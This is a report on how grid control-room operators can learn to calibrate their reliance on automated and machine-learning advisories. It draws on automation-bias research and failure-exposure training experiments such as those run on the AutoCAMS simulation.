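# Training Control Room Operators for Calibrated Reliance on Automated Advisories

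## How grid control rooms use automated advisories

A system operator works in a control room, monitoring and directing the transmission grid, the network of high-voltage lines that carries electricity from power plants to the places that use it. Operators work in real time and almost entirely through software, which shows them alarms, estimates of the power flowing on each line, demand forecasts and sometimes a suggested remedy. An automated advisory is any alert, estimate, forecast or recommended action that software gives an operator, who then decides what to do.

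Operators depend on automated advisories because most of them are right. An operator who follows every advisory will eventually act on a wrong one, but double-checking them all takes too long to keep up with changes on the grid. Calibrated reliance means following an advisory when it is likely to be right and checking or rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. Training and software design can both help operators build this habit.

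### Who operates the grid, and how fast

*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of primary and backup transmission control centres in the United States at about 140. Together they process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. A utility's control room manages the utility's own lines, while a reliability coordinator oversees a wider region and has the final say on reliability. In much of the country, an independent system operator also runs the market that determines which power plants generate. An independent system operator is an organisation, whereas a system operator is a person who works in a control room.

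The time operators have to make a decision varies widely. Some decisions concern the next day, such as whether a crew may take a line out of service for repair or whether enough plants will be running for the evening peak. Others must be made within minutes. Generation has to match demand continuously because the lines store almost no energy. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and the worse the overload, the less time the operator has to bring the line back under its limit.

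### Following one overload

Suppose that on a hot afternoon two lines feed a city, along with some smaller routes. Line A carries 380 megawatts against a limit of 500, and Line B carries 300. (The figures are invented for the example.)

Operators monitor the grid through remote terminal units, electronic devices wired to substation equipment that send readings of voltage, power flow, and the position of each circuit breaker. A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) gathers these readings and carries commands back to the substations, so an operator can open a breaker many miles away. SCADA is part of the energy management system, the suite of programs a control room runs on.

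Some points on the grid have no meter, some communication links fail, and some meters drift. So a second program, the state estimator, combines the readings with a model of how the network is connected to calculate the voltage at every bus, a point where lines meet. The standard method looks for the voltages x that minimize the sum of wᵢ(zᵢ − hᵢ(x))², where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that reading should be if the voltages were x, and wᵢ is a weight, larger for meters that engineers trust more. Choi and colleagues report that the calculation typically finishes within 60 seconds and finds a solution in about 99.9% of cases.

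A solution can still rest on bad inputs. In one example from Choi and colleagues, the meters show 58 megawatts on a line while the breakers at its ends appear to be open, so no power should flow. The model may be out of date and a breaker really closed, or the meter may be wrong, and someone has to find out which.

The third program, real-time contingency analysis, starts from the state estimate and simulates the failure of each piece of equipment on a list, one at a time. For a pair of lines, the flow on A after B fails is roughly the current flow on A plus the share of B's flow that would shift to A. If Line A carries 380 megawatts now and half of Line B's 300 would shift to it, A would carry 380 + 150 = 530 megawatts after the failure, 30 over its limit. Nothing is wrong on the grid yet. The advisory concerns an overload that would occur if Line B failed, and the operator has to decide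 whether to pay now to prevent it.

If Line A had really exceeded 500 megawatts, the operator would also have received a SCADA alarm, since SCADA raises one whenever a reading crosses a set threshold. Alarms are the most common advisory and the hardest to keep up with. Choi and colleagues estimate that transmission operators in Texas see about 1,000 alarms on an average day, and that the count could exceed 100,000 a day during the winter storm of February 2021. They derived both figures from the number of components in the network, not from logged alarms, so the figures indicate only the scale of the problem.

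In the sequence Choi and colleagues describe, the operator next asks what the reading means, whether it is normal, why it is happening, and what will follow if it persists. The operator then finds the procedure that applies, simulates possible remedies, hears what colleagues recommend, issues an instruction, and looks again afterwards. Experienced operators shorten this sequence. Choi and colleagues cite the psychologist Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model, in which experts act by matching the current situation to a similar one they have met before.

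The operator has a few remedies for Line A. One is redispatch, in which a plant on the sending side generates less and a plant near the city generates more. This costs money. Opening or closing breakers to send the power along a different path costs almost nothing, but a good combination is hard to find by hand. The last resort is cutting off some customers.

Each program along the way produced an advisory, and each relied on the one before. An error in a breaker's recorded position can pass into the state estimate and from there into the predicted overload, where nothing on the screen marks it as an error. (Automatic generation control, which continually adjusts the output of power plants, is a different kind of thing. It acts without waiting for an operator's decision, so it gives no advisory.)

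The programs also stop working from time to time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, counted 220 losses of energy management functions that companies reported from 2018 to 2020 (*Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)*, 2021). Of these, 103 involved the state estimator or contingency analysis. The median outage lasted about an hour. None led to a loss of generation, lines or customers' supply, and NERC judged the systems highly reliable. The yearly count fell from 88 to 58, but NERC attributes part of the decline to a rule change that led companies to stop reporting partial losses. Operators usually know when a program has gone down. A failure is more dangerous when nobody notices it, as when operators in Ohio lost their alarm program before the blackout of August 2003.

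### Where machine learning enters

The tools described so far all run on equations and thresholds that engineers wrote, whereas machine-learning tools use patterns that a program has extracted from past data. Machine-learning tools reach the control room in three main forms, which are at very different stages.

Forecasting is the type of automated advisory in regular use. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the organisation that manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, describes two forecasting tools that were already running in August 2025. One forecasts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the demand of large flexible loads, meaning big customers that can change their consumption quickly. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and both update every hour.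 Each tool averages the forecasts of seven different models, and an eighth, a neural network, supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather. An average is usually steadier than any one model, but on its own it doesn't show how much the seven disagree. ERCOT's staff use the tools in live grid operations to analyse problems that show up in the market, which is different from an operator deciding about Line A.

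TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, has brought a tool called GridOptions into its control room to recommend ways of relieving congestion, the term for lines at or near their limits. *C2 GridOptions Tool* (2024) describes the first version, which works a day ahead and proposes breaker changes that would relieve overloads without TenneT having to pay plants to change their output. The tool can find solutions that operators had not used before. It uses an optimiser to search for a varied set of good options, so it is artificial intelligence in a broad sense but not necessarily machine learning.

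GridOptions is more advanced than most similar tools. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found in an undated review that current switching tools were still in test environments or gave control rooms only limited support. A few grid companies were in the early stages of using machine learning for switching. In most cases, operators got advice from a support team that ran the simulations, rather than directly from the tool. NESO also found no product that handled heat limits, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale.

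Assistants built on language models were at the pilot stage in 2025. That July the California Independent System Operator, which balances supply and demand for about 80% of the state, began a trial of Genie for outage management, the handling of requests to take equipment out of service, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI’s generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). The vendor, OATI, said the operator would evaluate how well Genie analysed varied data and operating procedures. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the project began with months of listening sessions with more than 200 staff. The purpose was to reduce the work of finding and assembling information, and the article quotes a project member as saying "we're not really doing predictions here". ERCOT's August 2025 review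 still listed language-model support for real-time decisions as a potential use.

The more ambitious advisory systems are still research prototypes. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a December 2025 slide deck by Kroposki, presents two from the US government's National Laboratory of the Rockies. eGridGPT combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid to recommend actions. SEA-IT sorts large numbers of alarms and offers the operator a series of next steps. In the slides' example, it proposes restarting a dead communication link, rerunning the power flow calculation, and then redispatching generation, with little more than a yes-or-no choice at each step. Kroposki leaves open how to validate such a system.

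Grid companies were cautious about AI in 2026. In October, Khan (2026) wrote *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* for PJM, which coordinates the grid across much of the eastern United States. Khan listed outage planning, forecasting and operator training among the possible uses, but ruled out autonomous operation, writing that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". The only AI tool Khan described as already in use reviews applications to connect new power plants, which is office work. In July, Larson (2026) reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department was funding AI tools to support operators in real time.

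Nobody outside the utilities has a complete list of the automated tools they run. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reported that on 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulator gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations. The regulator named risks including invented answers, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness", a tendency to break when conditions change.

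### What differs for the operator

When contingency analysis predicts 530 megawatts on Line A, an engineer who doubts the figure can check the flows, the share shifted onto Line A and the breaker positions used to calculate it. A forecast averaged from seven models can't be traced step by step in this way. ERCOT acknowledges that this makes power system experts hesitant to rely on machine-learning recommendations, and it favours techniques that estimate how much each input contributed to a result. These help, but an estimate of which inputs mattered is not a sufficient reason to believe the output. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, reported that outputs nobody can audit were also holding back wider use of AI at utilities, beyond the control room.

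Not knowing how an advisory was produced matters less when operators can test it. They can run a proposed breaker change through an ordinary power flow simulation before anyone touches a breaker, whatever method produced the proposal. They can compare an assistant's summary of a procedure with the procedure itself, if there is time. But at four o'clock they cannot test a forecast for six. They can only judge whether it looks plausible and whether the model does well on days like this one.

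The older tools use power flow equations, which hold in a heatwave or a blizzard if the inputs are right. A learned model is reliable to the extent that current conditions resemble its training data, and Choi and colleagues note that most machine-learning forecasts do worse in extreme weather. By Kroposki's figures, demand in the 2021 Texas winter storm reached 69 gigawatts, compared with 57 for a typical winter peak and 67 for an extreme one. A model trained on earlier winters would have had hardly any examples of such a day, when operators most needed a good forecast.

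The tool may also change while operators are using it. ERCOT expects to tune its models continually because the grid is changing, sometimes very fast. Engineers also update older software, revising the network model whenever a substation opens, but they can tell operators exactly what they added. After a model is retrained on new data, its errors may shift to different hours or different weather, and no list of changes will show where. An operator who has learned over two summers when to doubt a forecast may find that the lesson no longer applies.

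Grid companies decide what goes into a course through a standard five-step method called the systematic approach to training (SAT). PER-005-2, the North American training standard, requires them to use it for their system operators. In analysis, the company lists the tasks of the job and works out what a person must know and be able to do to perform each one. In design, trainers turn that list into learning objectives and decide how to test them. In development, they produce the lessons and simulator exercises, and in delivery they put operators through them. In evaluation, the company tests the trainees, watches how they perform on the job, and uses the results to revise the earlier steps. The courses operators take today start from these task lists, so the wording of a list affects what operators practice. If a company lists "relieve a predicted overload" but not "decide whether the predicted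 overload is real", it would have no reason to build an exercise around a breaker that the model shows as open while 58 megawatts flow through it.

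## What calibrated reliance means, and how it fails

An operator deciding whether a predicted overload is real has to judge how far to rely on the software that predicted it. Psychologists studied this kind of judgement long before machine learning reached control rooms, mostly in pilots and in students acting as pilots. Their terms distinguish several mistakes that look alike to an observer, and a trainer who confuses them may correct the wrong one.

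Parasuraman and Riley defined the basic terms in a 1997 review. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it properly or let it skew their decisions. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped. Use is a person's choice to turn automation on or off, and abuse is automating a job without regard to how the people involved will then perform. They found that the common cause of disuse is false alarms, which often occur because designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is.

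*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of misuse and disuse. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and ran aground because the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, roughly a feeling that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you stand to lose. Reliance is what you then do. Beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. Operators may act on a forecast they distrust because there is no time to make another, or skip a switching tool they trust because setting up the case takes longer than working out the answer by hand.

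A trainer cannot learn from a trust questionnaire whether operators rely on a tool well. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) found that software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms helped some clinicians on some cases and led others into errors. These errors could occur even in clinicians who reported mistrusting the software.

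Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust tends to produce misuse, and distrust tends to produce disuse. But a person can have about the right amount of trust on average and still be badly wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two more properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of a system (functional specificity) and changes as conditions change (temporal specificity). If a demand forecast is excellent on ordinary days and poor in ice storms, an operator who trusts it "fairly well" all year will trust it too little on ordinary days and too much in ice storms, when the forecast matters most.

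Operators can base their trust in a tool on how well it has performed, how it works, and what it was designed for. They can't trace a learned forecast step by step, so they have to depend mostly on its past performance and intended use. Knowing the intended use helps because a day-ahead tool can look just as authoritative when someone consults it about the next ten minutes.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

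An alarm system advises the operator to act when it sounds and implies that nothing needs doing when it is quiet. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer uses "compliance" for acting on an alarm and "reliance" for not acting because there is no alarm. Most other researchers use "reliance" for both, so "relying on silence" is a clearer name for not acting when there is no alarm.

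Operators can have good reason to trust an alarm's silence but not its warnings. An alarm that often sounds for nothing gives them reason to doubt it when it sounds, but it may rarely miss a real problem. Meyer had suggested this distinction after an earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, in which students looked for a visual signal with the help of a warning light. The students adjusted partly to how good the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. They found worthless warnings hardest to ignore when the display merged them with the information they were judging. A grid display does much the same when it colours a line red beside its flow reading.

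Automation bias is using automated advice instead of seeking and weighing other information. Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who worked with NASA, introduced the term with colleagues after studying pilots in a simulated flight. The bias leads to commission errors, in which people act on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the automation gave no alert. Alberdi and colleagues connect these errors to Meyer's terms, attributing commission errors to undue compliance and omission errors to undue reliance on the absence of alerts.

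In *Automation*, a report to NASA on work done with Mosier, Skitka measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to track a target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, about one every 40 seconds, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

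On the six events without an announcement, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had one. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. These students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy, thinking it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

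The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for those without it. Removing the aid would have prevented the new errors but brought back a larger number of old ones.

These were students with ten minutes of practice, so their error rates are weak evidence of how certified system operators would perform. Checking was also unusually easy because a glance at a gauge was always enough, whereas on a real grid the meter may be the faulty part. Experience doesn't remove the problem, though. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout the period when it was failing.

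Writers on AI have adopted these terms. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define automation bias more loosely, as over-relying on an automated system. They trace it to the system's design and the organisation's rules as well as to the user. On that view, a utility can cause automation bias, for example by telling operators to follow a tool unless they can prove it wrong.

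### Attention and complacency

Researchers used to treat automation bias and complacency as separate problems. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who is taking a phone call, approving a line outage and working through alarms will focus on those tasks because they aren't automated. The automated task gets whatever attention is left, which does no harm on most days.

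This account explains why both problems affect experts as well as beginners, since experts also have limited attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias in individuals or teams. Their conclusion may not hold for every kind of training. Telling people that a tool can fail is a weak form of training, as Skitka's students showed. Experimenters have tried a stronger form, in which trainees experience the failures themselves in AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system.

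"Complacency" is a troublesome word because it sounds like a character flaw. The US reporting system for aviation incidents defines it as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator", when the fault may lie in the design (quoted in *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance).

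Alberdi and colleagues point out that a tool with many false prompts can make its users miss things even when nobody over-relies on it, because dealing with the prompts takes up time they need for searching. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators often know a tool is unreliable and depend on it anyway to save effort for other work. Attempts to measure complacency as a personality trait have given contradictory results. Lee and See report a study in which people with high scores on a complacency scale caught 53% of automation failures, against 19% for people with low scores. Gawron reports another study in which the high scorers did worse.

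An operator who checks automation exactly as often as they should will still miss some failures, because nobody can check everything. A missed failure therefore does not prove that the operator checked too little. Complacency has to mean checking automation less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so judging whether an operator was complacent requires a standard for how often they should check.

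Bagheri and Jamieson built such a standard for a flight simulation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention, found the one with the lowest penalty, and compared it with what participants in an earlier experiment had done. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently at first but improved over time, which does not fit well with growing complacency. Under the penalties they assumed, the best pattern of checking did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but under other penalties reliability matters a great deal.

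### When a check is worth making

A simple rule for a single advisory needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the advisory is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the loss from acting on the wrong advisory, and C the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the operator pays C and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for a total of C + p(1 − d)L. Checking is worthwhile when the second figure is lower than the first, which works out to:

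p × d × L > C

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the overload prediction for Line A has a 5% chance of being wrong, that redispatching unnecessarily would cost $4,000, and that comparing breaker positions with flow readings would expose the error 80% of the time. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $4,000 = $160. On a quiet afternoon, the few minutes it takes might be worth $50, so the operator should check. In a storm, when those minutes would otherwise go to restoring service to a town, they might be worth $500, so the operator should act on the prediction without checking. An observer could mistake this for complacency.

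People most easily forget the quantity d. Rerunning the contingency analysis on the same state estimate won't reveal that a breaker's recorded position is wrong, because the program will return the same 530 megawatts. A useful check uses information the advisory did not depend on and finishes before the decision is due.

The rule leaves out two things. First, a check can mislead, as when an operator misreads a meter and rejects a sound advisory. If this happens with probability f and causes a loss M, checking adds an expected loss of (1 − p)fM, which can outweigh the benefit when the tool is nearly always right. Second, an operator who never checks cannot notice that p has changed, so an occasional check is justified even when the rule doesn't require one.

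### One model under two conditions

It is hard to estimate p because the share of advisories that are wrong depends on how common the problem is as well as on the tool. Dziho (2026) illustrates this with a small example in *Artificial Intelligence*, a March talk for Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in most of Texas. Dziho trained a model to flag buses whose voltage was likely to stray too far from normal, using 180 buses on a medium-voltage distribution network. The model was a teaching exercise with artificial voltage limits and a single snapshot of the network, and no utility runs it.

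The published results cover 45 buses, presumably the quarter of the data that Dziho held back for testing. Of 21 stressed buses, the model flagged 16 and missed 5. Of 24 normal buses, it flagged 2 and cleared 22. So 16 of its 18 alarms were right, or 89%. Dziho's slide mislabels this figure "False alarm rate". The false-alarm rate is 2 out of 24, about 8%. When the model gave no alarm, it was right 22 times out of 27, or 81%.

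Nearly half the buses in this sample were stressed, a much higher share than a real network would normally have. Suppose instead that 2% were stressed, and that the model still caught 76% of stressed buses and falsely flagged about 8% of normal ones. Out of 10,000 buses, 200 would be stressed, and the model would flag 152 of them and miss 48. It would also flag about 817 of the 9,800 normal buses, so only 152 of its 969 alarms, or about 16%, would be correct. Of the 9,031 buses without an alarm, 48 would be stressed, so the absence of an alarm would correctly indicate a normal bus about 99.5% of the time.

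The 16% is a rough estimate. The false-alarm rate comes from just two buses. With one, the 16% would be 27%, and with four it would be 9%. It is also generous to assume that both rates stay the same when conditions change, since a model trained where half the buses were in trouble may behave differently where hardly any are. But no plausible correction would bring the figure back to 89%.

The last column of the table uses the checking rule to give the smallest loss that would justify a check by the operator, assuming a check costs $50 and finds 90% of errors. When there is an alarm, the loss is the cost of acting unnecessarily. When there is no alarm, it is the cost of leaving a stressed bus alone.

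| Buses under stress | Output | Chance it is wrong | Smallest loss that justifies a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (Dziho's sample) | Alarm | 11% | $500 |
| 47% (Dziho's sample) | Silence | 19% | $300 |
| 2% (assumed) | Alarm | 84% | $66 |
| 2% (assumed) | Silence | 0.5% | about $10,500 |

In the sample, operators have slightly more reason to doubt the model's silence than its alarms. When the problem rate is 2%, they should check nearly every alarm before acting on it, but they don't need to check when there is no alarm unless missing a problem would be very serious. An operator who learned to use the model on days with many problems would trust its alarms too much and its silence too little on ordinary days.

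A single score for the tool would hide all of this. Dziho reports 84% accuracy, the share of all buses that the model classified correctly. If 2% of buses warranted an alarm, accuracy would rise to about 91%, even though five out of six alarms would be false. A program that never raised an alarm would score 98%. Operators therefore have to calibrate their reliance separately for each function of a tool and for the grid conditions that day.

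## Letting trainees experience automation failures

In failure-exposure training, the automation sometimes fails during an exercise so that trainees experience its errors. Most of the evidence comes from psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, who tested engineering students on a simulated spacecraft. Students who had experienced a failure checked the automation more carefully afterwards than students who had only been told that it could fail. But they mostly checked the function that had failed, and some who checked everything still followed wrong advice.

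### The AutoCAMS simulation

AutoCAMS simulates the life-support plant of a spacecraft. Its five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges, and they run automatically until a fault occurs. A valve may leak, block or stick open, or a sensor may give false readings. The operator has to notice the fault, find its cause and order the right repair, because the wrong one leaves the fault in place. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which a person or an automated system has to keep the affected subsystem stable.

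When an aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) detects a fault, it sounds an alarm, names a cause and, in most versions, lists the steps to take. It can therefore fail in two ways, by giving no alarm during a fault or by naming the wrong cause. Students also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever it appears, which leaves them less attention for the plant.

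Each plant reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it, then shows for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the experimenters know which readings a student opened and when. To measure how much students check the alarm function, they count clicks per minute in the two minutes before a fault, while AFIRA indicates that all is well. To measure how well students check the diagnosis, they first identify the readings that would confirm or refute the cause AFIRA gives. A simple fault needs two readings and a harder one three or four. The hardest also require the student to try a control action and watch the result. The score is the share of those readings that the student opened before ordering a repair, so opening three out of four scores 0.75.

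This provides the standard needed to measure complacency, but the standard is strict. A perfect score requires checking every diagnosis completely, however much time and effort that takes. An operator who weighed p × d × L against C would sometimes be right to skip a check.

### Training with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), recruited 24 students and excluded one for not following the instructions. The students learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. In a second session, they spent an hour practising on ten faults with a diagnostic aid called AFIRA. The experimenters told all of them that AFIRA could fail and that they should check it. For half the students, AFIRA gave no alarm for two of the ten faults. These students had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback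 every 20 minutes to make sure they knew which faults AFIRA had missed.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly, stayed silent for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

Students who had experienced missed alarms in training opened about 19 readings a minute while AFIRA showed no alarm, compared with 14 for students who had only been warned. When the tenth fault occurred without an alarm, 18.2% of the students with failure experience overlooked it until the plant was in a critical state, compared with 80% of the others. At the thirteenth fault the figures were 18.2% and 22.2%. By then the students who had only been warned had experienced a missed alarm during the test, and that one experience seems to have been enough to close most of the gap.

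The groups were very small. The 18.2% figure represents two people out of eleven, so one more person would have moved it by nine points. The difference at the tenth fault is too large to attribute easily to chance, but its exact size is unreliable.

When AFIRA gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students ordered the repair it proposed, even though all of them had just experienced two faults that it missed. These students were split almost equally between the two groups. Earlier in the test, both groups had opened about 60% of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, so experiencing missed alarms had not made students check diagnoses more.

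Individual students differed in how thoroughly they checked AFIRA's diagnoses. On the first nine faults, when AFIRA was right every time, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had opened 49%. Trainers can therefore get some idea of which operators will miss bad advice by watching how they check good advice.

### Why the benefit stays with the function that failed

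An earlier Berlin experiment, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, used wrong diagnoses in training instead of missed alarms. Trainees who experienced the wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not look at the plant more often while AFIRA was giving no alarm. The second result came from an exploratory analysis and is weak evidence on its own, but it closely mirrors the missed-alarm experiment.

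The pattern also held a week after training. In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated plant whose automation was either fully reliable, prone to wrong diagnoses or prone to missing faults. They returned a week later for a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. People who had trained with missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the automation gave a wrong diagnosis.

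Bahner and colleagues regard this narrowness as a strength because the students were distinguishing a reliable function from an unreliable one. Lee and See expect well-calibrated trust to have this functional specificity. Trust isn't always this specific, since an earlier process control study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spread between functions of the same system.

A plausible explanation is that trainees learn a different habit from each kind of failure and can practise one without needing the other. They learn from missed alarms to look around when nothing seems to be happening, and from wrong diagnoses to open the readings after an alarm before ordering a repair.

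The students had reason to doubt the alarms and no particular reason to doubt the diagnoses, but a short run of correct diagnoses is weak evidence that a tool is reliable. A tool that is wrong 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of giving 20 correct diagnoses in a row (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function, since trainees won't apply what they learn from one function's failures to the others on their own.

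### Training with a wrong diagnosis

The largest of the Berlin experiments tested whether one early wrong diagnosis protects people against a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), recruited 88 students and accepted only those who could already find faults by hand. This version of AFIRA carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. The students heard that AFIRA was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always check it.

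Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. AFIRA then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one that ended the session. The students expected more blocks, so they could not tell that the session was about to end.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
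| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Experiencing one early automation failure cut the error rate by more than three quarters. This estimate is based on only eleven errors in total, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

Reichenbach and colleagues also asked the students in the longer sessions to rate their trust in AFIRA from 1 to 10. Among students who had seen no failure, trust rose for three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Among those who experienced a failure at the start, trust dropped at once and took roughly 20 correct diagnoses to recover. These students kept checking carefully as their trust returned, opening 97.4% of the necessary readings throughout, compared with 92.0% for students without an early failure. A utility that surveyed operators'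 trust after such a course might therefore conclude that the effect had worn off even though the operators were still checking as carefully as before.

### Why a warning does little

Nearly all the students in these experiments who followed a wrong diagnosis had been told explicitly that AFIRA could be wrong. Reichenbach and colleagues explain this with two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises trust a little, and a person who trusts the aid may skip part of a check. Because the aid is usually right, skipping the check saves effort and does no harm, so the person skips more next time. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one, because it has consequences.

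Warning trainees that the tool can fail does not interrupt either loop, because the warning comes once, before the work begins, and every later correct diagnosis seems to contradict it. The warning also leaves out what trainees would need to act on it, such as how often the tool fails, what a failure looks like on the screen, and which reading would expose it. A trainee who has encountered a wrong diagnosis knows at least one example of what a failure looks like and which reading exposes it.

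That doesn't make warnings useless. The warned students did check, in some experiments more than 90% of what they should have. Because the Berlin psychologists warned everybody, their experiments measure what a failure adds to a warning but can't show how much of the checking the warning itself produced. Two of the 44 students who had experienced an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis.

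### Looking without seeing

Operators can check an automated diagnosis completely and still miss that it is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found this in an experiment with 56 students in four equal groups. One group worked without the decision aid, AFIRA. The other three each had a different version of it, of which one gave only a diagnosis, another also listed actions to take, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed.

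While AFIRA was right, the three groups that used it identified almost every fault correctly, and the group without it identified about 91%. The students with the most automated version were also the quickest, at about 21 seconds per fault, compared with about 28 for the other two versions. AFIRA then gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students who had it followed the advice. Between 36% and 50% did so depending on the version, and the differences between versions could easily be due to chance. Of the 14 students working without AFIRA, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

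Eleven of those 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. The log also recorded viewing times, which showed that students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while students who missed it moved through the contradictory readings at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

The 88-student experiment, which the 2012 paper also reports, tested this idea. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, and the student then had to report what the readings had shown. Of the 11 who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have fitted AFIRA's diagnosis, when it had been much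 lower. The fifth student reported the contradictory evidence correctly but had followed the advice anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings they had checked.

These numbers are small, and recall is an imperfect measure of what people noticed, since someone might see a low flow, dismiss it and then misremember it. But the two experiments point to the same conclusion using different evidence, timing in one and recall in the other.

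Trainers therefore cannot tell from a log of opened screens which ones the operator understood. An operator who has called up the breaker positions on every alarm for two years may still not notice when one is wrong. Telling operators to check more would not help with this error, because the five students had already checked everything.

### Professionals, rare failures and long intervals

The AutoCAMS experiments used students who had known the plant for a few days at most, so they didn't test whether failure-exposure training works on certified operators. Evidence from medicine shows that professionals also follow wrong automated advice, but not that this training would prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from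 a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but more than half of the experts' ratings were still wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment began with a run of correct advice, much as a good software rollout does. However, it was a simulation in which the suggestions were wrong unusually often, so its figures are weak evidence of how often radiologists err in practice.

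Real failures are much rarer than those in the experiments. A slide deck published by the National Academies uses the term "black swan" for a failure that a typical user never encounters because it is so rare, such as one case in a thousand. An operator who gets 20 switching recommendations a year from a tool that is wrong once in a thousand would wait 50 years on average for the first wrong one. Operators therefore will not learn about such failures on the job. Trainers have to insert failures more often than they really occur, which can make trainees distrust a tool that is nearly always right.

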